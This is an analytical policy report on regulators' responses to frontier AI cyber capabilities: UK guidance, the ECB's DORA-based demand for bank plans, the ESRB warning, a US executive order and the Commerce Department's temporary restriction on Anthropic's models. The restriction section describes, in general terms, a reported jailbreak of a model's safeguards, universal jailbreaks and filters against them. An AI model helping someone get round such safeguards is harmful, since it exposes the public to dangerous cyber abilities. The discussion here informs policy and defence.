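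Guidance is also easy to forget or withdraw. The April bulletin from the OCC (2026) and its fellow regulators ended guidance in place since 2011, without a vote in Congress. British regulators have so far followed up on their May statement. The FCA published a review of firms' experience in September and examples of good and poor practice in October, and the draft guidance followed in November. But frontier AI was in the news throughout those months, so this record doesn't show whether regulators would keep following up if attention faded.

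Firms also complain that they may feel obliged to follow guidance that officials describe as optional, without the chance to object that a formal rule would give them. A consultation like Britain's largely addresses this complaint, but it adds several months.

Guidance was the right choice in the spring, because officials knew little about the models and the basic advice was sound whatever they learned later. By December, limited knowledge was a weaker reason to rely on guidance alone. A supervisor that has spent half a year asking banks about patching should know which ones are slow, and can set a deadline for those banks without imposing it on every bank.

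### Whether banks have changed anything

Anyone can check whether guidance is still on an authority's website. To find out whether examiners apply it, an outsider has to rely on indirect signs, such as published inspection findings, figures in speeches or answers to a parliamentary committee. A bank can see better evidence, because examiners send it a list of the documents they want before a visit. If that list has not changed since 2025, the examiners are probably not applying the guidance.

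The effect on banks is harder to measure. A supervisor needs to know how long unrepaired flaws have been open and how many repairs caused an outage, as well as how quickly the bank completes repairs. Suppose a bank repaired 100 serious flaws in April, typically within 20 days, and had 10 others that had been open for more than two months. In October it repaired 300, typically within eight days, but 150 others had been open for more than two months. The bank looks much faster if the supervisor counts only finished repairs, but it may have fixed the easy flaws and left the difficult ones. To assess recovery, the date and result of the last full test are more useful than a written plan.

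The best public evidence of change comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 64% of respondents named the handling and patching of flaws when asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention to cyber resilience. The authorities had asked for this in May. But the question was about attention, not about whether firms had made repairs. It also covered frontier AI in general, so news reports about Mythos may have influenced respondents more than the joint statement did.

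The survey is also small, with 196 respondents, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered in full, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results do not describe the whole sector, and firms that take AI seriously may have been more willing to respond.

The findings on suppliers are less encouraging. For the most important AI systems that came from outside companies, 81% of respondents relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances, which is close to what the senior manager in the PRA's case had done. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that many firms described their cloud providers as both critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. Much remained to be done, though these figures don't show whether firms had improved since May.

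Other evidence is mixed and mostly second-hand. One person familiar with British supervisors' thinking told Reuters in October that banks were so far doing a good job of using frontier AI to find flaws and speed up patching. That month, the FCA reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff had no clear way to raise problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

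Recovery may provide a clearer test because it is so expensive. In October, British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, using systems entirely separate from a bank's main technology. They planned to work with the industry rather than impose a requirement. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that the draft guidance a month later included an expectation that firms could rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker might have corrupted. Banks' technology budgets for 2027 should show which of them took that expectation seriously.

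The number of incidents is a poor measure of success. Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. Banks could have improved their defences while attackers improved faster, or firms could have reported a larger share of incidents.

Britain should have better data after 18 March 2027, when binding rules on incident reporting take effect. Regulators completed these rules in March 2026, before the Mythos announcement. Most banks and larger firms will have to notify regulators within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, and send a final report within 30 working days of resolving it, according to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* (2026). Supervisors will be able to compare how long firms take to recover. But firms will not have to report near misses, so the data will leave out attacks that a timely patch prevented.

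## Requiring plans under existing law

The ECB went further than the authorities that had only issued guidance. On 7 July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, it wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly and gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. It could do this under existing law because DORA already required these banks to manage the risks in their technology. The ESRB published a formal warning the same day, addressed mainly to authorities rather than individual banks.

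### What DORA already required

DORA applies to most kinds of financial firm in the EU. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) describes it as a framework for identifying, managing, monitoring and reducing technology risks, including cyber-attacks. A bank's board is responsible for those risks even when an outside company runs the systems. The bank must keep and test backup and recovery arrangements, report serious incidents to its supervisor, and maintain a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. DORA also provides for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a bank's systems, and lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers.

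These duties give supervisors a lot of information. In 2025 German firms reported 733 serious technology incidents to BaFin, about 70% of them from banks, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). The supplier registers are less complete. The ESRB points out that some firms don't have to keep one, and that a register may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, such as an open-source component inside a product a bank has bought.

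DORA doesn't say how many days a bank may take to install a patch. Banks can use that gap to excuse delays, but supervisors can also use it to ask for more when the threat changes.

### From a general duty to a dated demand

Much like the British authorities in May, the ECB reasoned that meeting an existing duty now takes more work because attackers have become faster. Unlike them, it also required every bank to produce a document by a set date.

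In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the banks that DORA's requirements remained valid and that the new models mainly increased the speed and scale of existing risks. She called on each bank, "in line with these requirements", to assess the threat without delay and send an action plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the ECB and national officials who supervise that bank all year. These officials would therefore already know many of the bank's weaknesses.

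Buch named no penalty for banks that failed to comply. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB planned no sanctions but could compare the plans and intervene where it found gaps. CursDeGuvernare's *Băncile europene trebuie să-și facă planuri pentru gestionarea riscurilor generate de AI*, citing Politico, also reports that ignoring the request would bring no direct sanction.

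A bank that sends no plan has not necessarily broken a rule, but it has given its supervisors a reason to check whether it is breaking DORA. If they find a serious weakness, they can order the bank to fix it. Becker (2026), in *EZB*, reports that the ECB's position in November was to follow up severe and persistent weaknesses promptly and take enforcement action if banks did not fix them. That position covered all kinds of weakness, and the ECB did not tie it to the AI plans.

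Even so, the ECB took a firmer approach than other large central banks. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of the Bank of England's own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. On the same day, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve recommended a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI.

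### What the ECB asked for

Each plan had to contain concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. Buch divided the work into immediate priorities and longer-term changes.

The first priority was anything an attacker could reach from outside, including cloud systems and connections to suppliers. Banks also had to prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches, have enough staff to install them, and watch their networks more closely for signs of a break-in. Boards had to check whether budgets and staffing were sufficient for this work.

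As part of the immediate work, Buch also wanted banks to find out whether their technology suppliers were ready to disclose and repair flaws faster, and to write arrangements for rapid repairs into their contracts. She reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for risks in services they have outsourced.

The longer-term work starts from the assumption that some attackers will get in. Banks should divide their networks into sections so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. They should replace old systems that no longer receive patches, or add other protection where they cannot. They should test their backups and recovery arrangements regularly, and rehearse harder cases, such as a previously unknown flaw that affects many systems at once, a destructive attack or the loss of a cloud provider.

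The ECB was strict about the deadline and the topics but flexible about nearly everything else. Buch offered the detailed measures "for consideration" and set no maximum time for installing a patch or restoring a service, so a bank could cover every topic and still set itself easy targets.

She also gave banks time for the work. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. It might also let a bank delay fixing problems found in earlier reviews if they had little to do with the new priorities. This was sensible, since the people who answer a supervisor's questions are often the ones who should be fixing the systems. But the ECB would have to wait five months longer for its regular data, in a year when the threat was changing quickly.

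The ECB still required banks to fix older weaknesses in the priority areas without delay, including any that remained from its 2024 cyber stress test. Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reported that banks needed to make improvements, starting with how they keep the business running after a hack.

Like the British authorities in May, Buch named no model. She described a long-term shift that did not depend on a single tool.

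### Telling a working plan from a paper exercise

A bank can answer every heading in the ECB's letter without committing itself to anything. The table contrasts vague entries with ones an examiner could check. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Vague entry | Entry an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | "We maintain an inventory of internet-facing systems" | Our scan found 340 exposed systems, 45 without an owner; we will assign owners by 30 November and shut down 60 systems by January |
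| Patching | "We will accelerate patching" | By March, six more engineers will help cut the typical time for critical repairs from 14 days to 3, without more failed updates |
| Detection | "We are exploring AI tools" | By February, someone with authority to disconnect a system will see every serious alert within 15 minutes, including at night |
| Suppliers | "We will seek assurance from key suppliers" | By June, our five payment suppliers will have contractual repair deadlines, and we will have practised working without one of them |
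| Old systems | "We will modernise over time" | We will replace the loan system by 2028; until then, only 20 staff can reach it |
| Recovery | "We review our backups annually" | In February we will rebuild the payment system on clean equipment from an offline backup, and report how long it took |

The examiner can start with the weaknesses the supervisor has already found. If the 2024 stress test showed that a bank could not restore a database in time, and the plan doesn't mention that database, the bank probably wrote the plan to satisfy the examiner rather than to use it. Next, the examiner can check whether the 2027 budget funds the plan. If the board has approved the plan but not the money for the six engineers, the examiner can't rely on the bank to patch its systems within three days.

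It then helps for the examiner to trace one recent flaw by asking when the bank learned about it, which systems had it, who approved the repair, and when the last system received it. The bank can collect the answers in an afternoon if its process works, so if it needs three weeks, the examiner has found a problem that the plan would not have revealed.

A bank that identifies a system it can't patch and explains how it will isolate that system is more believable than one that reports no unsolved problems.

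The ECB can also compare the plans, which no bank can do alone. Suppose 30 banks each expect the same software company to send its emergency team within two hours of an attack. Each plan may look sound, but the company has only one team, which could not help all 30 banks at once if an attack on its product hit them on the same morning.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it with the ECB's letter. It announced that its General Board had just raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March.

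Unlike an ESRB recommendation, a warning does not oblige the authorities that receive it to act or explain why they have not. The ESRB described this warning as "of a general nature" and did not list addressees. At various points it appealed to its own members, which include the EU's central banks and supervisors, to other relevant authorities, and to the public and private operators of payment and settlement systems.

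The ESRB wrote that supervisors should take the new models into account in their work and make sure that boards take responsibility and pay for the necessary defences. It also said operators should review and update their security. It set no deadlines and did not ask anyone to report back, but it promised to reassess the danger every quarter and consider further action.

The ESRB's most useful point is that hurried patches can cause outages. In its accompanying note, the ESRB cites the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which by some estimates cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. It also acknowledges that financial regulation slows repairs by requiring banks to assess and test changes first. A supervisor who demands faster patching under DORA therefore has to say how much testing a bank may skip in an emergency. The ECB asked for procedures that allow quick repairs while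 keeping systems stable, but left each bank to decide how to balance the two.

The ESRB refers to "policy options" in a footnote to the note, but the note has no chapter that sets them out. The suggestions are scattered through the two documents:

- Smaller firms could respond as a group, by extending existing industry initiatives to cover frontier AI.
- The European Commission could use the EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models even when they are based abroad.
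- The EU could arrange timely access to new models for all member states and all parts of the financial sector, so that a few favoured firms do not gain an advantage.
- Authorities could coordinate more closely, alongside the tests of cyber defences that they already run.

These ideas are reasonable, but the ESRB did not say who should carry them out or by when, so a finance ministry could agree with the whole warning and do nothing. The warning probably helped most by giving supervisors a reason to put cyber risk ahead of other work. It also gave the ECB's letter support from a body that looks at the whole financial system. In the warning, the ESRB cited the ECB's request as an example of what authorities were doing.

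### What the 2026 supervisory review found

On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review of the banks it supervises, in which it scores each bank's risks and sets its capital requirements. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports that 92% of the 108 banks reviewed had weaknesses in cyber security, supplier risk management and technology risk controls.

The figure counts banks in which supervisors found deficiencies, so a bank with one poorly drafted supplier contract could count the same as a bank that cannot restore its payment system. The ECB also combined three areas in one percentage, and its wording, quoted in Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026), does not show how many banks were weak in all three areas and how many in only one. The figure can hardly reflect the quality of the AI plans, which had been due less than three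 weeks earlier.

It is also consistent with the progress since the 2024 stress test that Frank Elderson reported in June, because a bank that has fixed nine of its ten weaknesses still counts toward the 92%.

There is better evidence that the problems were serious. Technology and operational risk were again among the categories with the weakest scores. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores. That figure almost certainly refers to scores for technology or operational risk, not overall scores, because only a quarter of banks had a poor overall score in 2025 and 86% kept the same score in 2026.

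The ECB's response looks modest compared with these weaknesses. In 2026 it imposed new qualitative measures, which are orders to improve something other than capital, on 78 banks. The number of these measures fell by about half from the year before, and only 12% concerned operational risk, against 33% for credit risk. Bentzien, in *EZB lässt Eigenkapitalanforderungen weitgehend unverändert*, reported a 30% fall in 2025. If both figures cover the same kind of measure, the ECB issued about a third as many in 2026 as in 2024.

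This doesn't prove that the ECB had become more lenient on technology. It had redesigned the review to concentrate on the most severe problems, and many banks may still have been working through orders from earlier years. It may also have expected the action plans to make some orders unnecessary. But a bank's own plan is weaker than an order to fix a specific fault by a set date, and the ECB would need to issue such orders if the plans turned out to be poor.

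The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 suggest that it intends to keep checking. According to Europa Press, it plans on-site inspections of cyber security and outside suppliers, penetration tests under DORA, and further analysis of AI-driven threats. A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028* shows that operational resilience under DORA was already one of the ECB's two main priorities in November 2025. This work is therefore part of the ECB's routine and does not depend on continued alarm about Mythos.

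### After the deadline

On 1 December, a month after the plans were due, Buch told the European Parliament's economic affairs committee that the number and intensity of cyber-attacks had risen considerably over the past year, according to Politis' *ΕΚΤ*. About 40% of the disruptions that banks reported under DORA involved outside suppliers. She mentioned the July request and its deadline, but Politis reports no assessment of the plans and no count of the banks that delivered them on time.

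By early December, there was no public sign that the ECB had rejected a plan or threatened a bank with a penalty over one. That is weak evidence of the plans' quality, because the ECB's procedure has no formal step for approving or rejecting them. Each supervisory team discusses the plan with its bank and monitors progress, so a team that found a plan inadequate would probably ask for a better one in private.

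The public is more likely to learn from the ECB's comparison of all the plans. Buch promised in July that the ECB would look for trends, common difficulties and areas for improvement, and share its conclusions with the banks. A bank that struggles to repair old systems could then learn how others have done it. It would help if the ECB also published totals, such as how many banks had set a deadline for critical repairs and how many had recently tested a full recovery.

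*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 3 December that others wanted authorities to move faster, with "quick and dirty" answers, and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The ECB's method does not meet the second demand, because it puts pressure on banks but not on the software makers whose patches they need.

### What the deadline gained and what it cost

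The ECB's request for plans makes the work harder for a bank to put off than guidance does. To submit a plan, the bank has to choose measures, find money for them and name who is responsible, and its supervisors can check a year later whether it kept those promises. The ECB could still cooperate in the way Bailey favoured, because it intended to share what it learned from the plans.

The ECB also acted faster than lawmakers usually do, but slowly compared with an attacker. Nearly seven months passed between the Mythos announcement and the deadline for the plans. Buch told banks to start work immediately, but a bank that waited until its plan was ready would have lost most of the time in which the strongest models were scarce. Euro area banks also had to write their plans without access to Mythos.

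The cost falls unevenly. On 2 July Buch told the European Parliament that high profits gave banks room to invest in technology and staff, Reuters reports. On average the banks are profitable, and Bentzien puts their return on equity at almost 11% in the second quarter, up from 9.5% in 2025. But even profitable banks need time to find or train engineers who understand a 30-year-old accounts system. The ESRB expects the burden to fall disproportionately on less well-equipped firms, because some costs, including that of dealing with regulators, are much the same whatever a firm's size.

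The ECB wrote only to the largest banks. The law firm A&O Shearman expected BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller ones, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). A savings bank with three security specialists should not have to produce the same document as Deutsche Bank. Its supervisor could ask for two pages on its exposed systems, main supplier and last recovery test, and let small banks that use the same technology answer together.

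The postponed questionnaire in February 2027 gives supervisors an early chance to check the large banks' plans against results. If a bank promised to make critical repairs in three days and still needs two weeks, its supervisors should find out why and order specific improvements if the bank has no good explanation.

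## Reviewing or restricting the model itself

The ECB could make demands only of banks, but the US government also acted on Anthropic and its models, and it changed course several times. Between March and the end of June 2026, it stopped using Anthropic's products, sought access to the newest of them, cancelled an executive order on AI hours before the signing, and signed a very similar one 12 days later. It then restricted two Anthropic models and lifted the restriction after 18 days.

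### The Treasury's change of position on Anthropic

The first of these decisions arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, not from concern about banks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The following Monday, Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of them, according to *US Treasury, federal housing agency ending use of Anthropic products* (Jones and Babu, 2026). *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (AFP, 2026) quotes him as writing that no private company would ever "dictate the terms of our national security".

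The Treasury gave up little at the time. A spokesman told FedScoop that the department had mostly used Claude Code, a tool that helps developers write software.

Mythos Preview meant the government gave up much more by keeping the ban. In the week of the announcement, the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, discussed the model with the department's cybersecurity team. By 14 April, six weeks after Bessent's post, Corcos hoped to get access within days so that his staff could search for vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. On 17 April Bessent joined a White House meeting between Dario Amodei and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other agencies. One official complained that the company was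 using its "cyber weapon" to make friends in government. Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's products.

A court ruling had made this change of position easier, because Bessent could talk to Amodei without first persuading Trump to withdraw the ban. In March a federal judge blocked parts of the Pentagon's designation and of the order to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government appealed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

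In June, officials at other agencies who had no new instructions still behaved as if the ban on dealing with Anthropic applied, although it had lost much of its legal force. One person familiar with the matter described a "general prohibition" on dealing with the company, even though the intelligence agencies already had Mythos, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). Five people complained that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed agencies on how to get and use the model. Anthropic itself had briefed the agencies' technology chiefs in early May.

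### The order that Trump did not sign

Mueller reports that Bessent spent the spring steering the administration away from its hands-off approach to AI and helped shape an executive order. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way.

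Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had just spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Politico also reported a more mundane reason, that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Most of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the argument, but Trump's explanation matches what Sacks reportedly told him.

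The draft was mild. It would have let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other selected organisations received them. The text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also rules out a compulsory licence.

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the government could hardly have written a more modest order, but they accepted that it had drawbacks. Developers that took part might release their models later than rivals, and government testers might struggle when six models appeared within three months, as had recently happened. Officials who helped to choose the first users could also favour some companies. They still supported the order because they thought that, without a settled procedure, the White House would have to improvise in a crisis and would probably overreact. They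 published that warning on 26 May, 17 days before the government restricted Anthropic's models.

The president's supporters were also divided. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing compulsory.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the revised order in private on 2 June. It gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines but places no new duties on AI developers or banks. The table shows the parts that matter most to finance, with dates counted from the signing. CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the NSA is its signals intelligence agency.

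| Task | Agencies responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| Help community banks, rural hospitals and others get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate | CISA | 2 July |
| Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" | 1 August |
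| Design a voluntary review of covered models before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | 1 August |

The classified test, or benchmark, determines which models are powerful enough for the review. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its questions, but it also means that banks cannot use the results to judge their own risk and that developers may find it hard to challenge a score. Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers when they consider it appropriate.

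A developer that wants a review first asks whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access to test the model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Officials can warn the developer about what they find, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

The choice of partners may matter more to banks than the test. Anthropic alone decided which banks could use Mythos Preview in April. Under the framework, the Treasury could argue for including smaller banks or a software company whose products many banks use.

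Much of the testing predated the order, as leading developers already gave models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, before release. The order added the classified threshold, the joint choice of partners and a leading role for the Treasury and the NSA.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides no money of its own, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. A later president can revoke it without Congress's approval, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

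### Warner and Bessent disagree about the changes

On 3 June, the day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned Bessent at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen and said a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, cut from 90 days to 30. Warner insisted that the draft he saw was "stronger than strictly voluntary", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

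The leaked May draft does not fully support either man. It already gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The period cut from 90 days to 30 was for the government's access to a model before release, so Bessent may have confused the two periods. The May draft was also voluntary throughout and contained the same ban on compulsory licensing, so Warner may have seen an earlier version.

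The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one other notable difference, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm who used to work for Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. Some in the industry had wanted to cut the access period to 14 days.

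The order was therefore weakened in an important way. Government testers lost up to two-thirds of their time with a model, and AISI's experience with Mythos Preview shows that results can depend heavily on the version tested and the effort put in. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. If he is right, more companies may join, and a short test of every leading model would be better than a long test of a few.

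Sacks also said the order was meant only for models that were a big step forward in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not for routine upgrades. The order lets the NSA's director set the threshold. If the director adopts Sacks's reading, a developer could reach a dangerous level of cyber ability through several modest upgrades, none of which would qualify for review.

Warner praised the NSA's role in testing and said the order could begin to address the threat to critical infrastructure. But he worried that officials might use the partnerships to make companies change their products or terms of service for political reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such terms made this a reasonable fear.

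Members of Congress also asked why a finance ministry should lead work on software flaws. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, answered that the biggest AI threats involved financial gain and that CISA would work alongside the Treasury. His answer explains why the Treasury cares about the problem, but not why it would coordinate repairs better than CISA.

### The letter of 12 June

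Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that took it off the market. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter took effect at once and applied only to Anthropic, whereas an ordinary export control covers everyone who sells a listed product.

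Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. The rule covered a French engineer in Anthropic's California office as well as a bank in Paris. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it shut down both models worldwide.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

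The law firm found that the department was using both powers in new ways. The department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule covered only a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets during training, which someone would need to run a copy. The Trump administration had chosen not to enforce that rule.

Lutnick also treated remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, his department had said that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export as long as they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that the department did not clearly have that power already.

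The letter was also unusually broad. Mayer Brown accepted that foreign military intelligence services might well want the models, but knew of no precedent for using that danger to restrict every foreign person in every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Three accounts of the danger

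The government said little in public about what had alarmed it. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Press reports traced the concern to research by Amazon, which had told senior officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if the safeguards failed, any customer might be able to use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted organisations. On the day the government lifted the restriction, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

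Anthropic called the restriction a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything new.

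Anthropic also pointed out that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic did not claim that the safeguards were perfect and expected someone to find such a method eventually.

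Outside critics focused on the organisations that lost access. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". The NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, was among them. Chinese models that anyone could download were also beginning to show similar abilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not examine the demonstration. But Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a strong argument, because the government left that model on the market. The government's best reply would be that a small bypass might lead to a larger one, and that officials had to act before they knew whether it would. That could justify briefly suspending Fable 5. It is a weaker reason for restricting Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had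 the abilities that the jailbreak was supposed to unlock.

The new order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review, so in June there was no agreed way to assess a reported jailbreak or its severity. Anthropic's model was recalled three days after its launch, even though the government had tested it beforehand.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It let about 100 trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off the market. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which made sense because Anthropic knew who was using it.

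On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and Sam Altman said the process was not quite "optimal". OpenAI complied without an order, probably because it had just seen what the government could do to a rival.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the letter, citing a Reuters report. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

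Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one technique and is weak evidence of how well the filter blocks others. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company drafted a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, including a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The scale could be the most useful result of the episode, because officials and developers had disagreed in June about how to judge a jailbreak's seriousness.

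| Part of the response | Position after 30 June |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reversed |
| Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department | In place, with the threat of new restrictions behind them |
| Filter against the reported jailbreak | In place; Anthropic controls it |
| Common scale for judging jailbreaks | In draft; voluntary |
| The department's claim to power over models and remote access | Not withdrawn |

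Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out using the voluntary review as compulsory approval. Lutnick had used a different law, so he had not broken that order. But Anthropic could not sell its model until the government agreed, which was much the same as needing a licence.

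### Why a letter was enough to undo it

Lutnick imposed the restriction by letter and could remove it the same way. Neither step required a vote in Congress, a public consultation or another regulator's agreement. Once he withdrew the letter, no underlying rule limited what Anthropic could sell. By contrast, DORA would still require banks to manage their technology risks if the ECB withdrew its July letter.

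The restriction also caused immediate problems for people who could complain. Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the NSA and large companies lost a tool they were using for defence. The benefit was hard to see, because the attacks it prevented might not have happened anyway, and it was shrinking as other developers caught up. To make such a restriction last, an authority would need to show the public what it prevents, which the government never did.

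The government also stood to gain from ending the restriction. Anthropic wanted to sell its models and the department wanted more cooperation, so both could accept a deal. Mueller reports that talks over the restriction also threatened to delay the executive order, which Bessent had worked on for months.

The department could have chosen a more durable method. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a temporary control based on technical features of the models that concern it. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the department would have to change a published rule to drop the control. But such a control takes longer to write, and a mistake in it would affect the whole industry.

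If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, it helped that the government could lift the restriction quickly, because customers lost less than three weeks. But the government could also end the matter without explaining whether the danger had passed or had never been serious. Lifting the restriction also made the lawsuit against it much less urgent, so the courts may never decide whether the department had the power it used.

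Anthropic's promises could last longer than the restriction, but they depend on the same official power. The public cannot check whether the company keeps them. A future Commerce Secretary could forget them or threaten a new restriction for reasons unrelated to security. On 12 June, Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, which would be firmer than these promises.

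### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. Officials said it had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities (White House, 2026). Its purpose is sound, because uncoordinated reporting duplicates work. If 40 banks use AI to scan the same payment software and each reports the same flaw, the software's maker gets 40 reports, many worded differently, and has to work out that they describe one problem. A clearinghouse could check the flaw once, send the maker a single report, and tell all 40 banks when the repair is ready.

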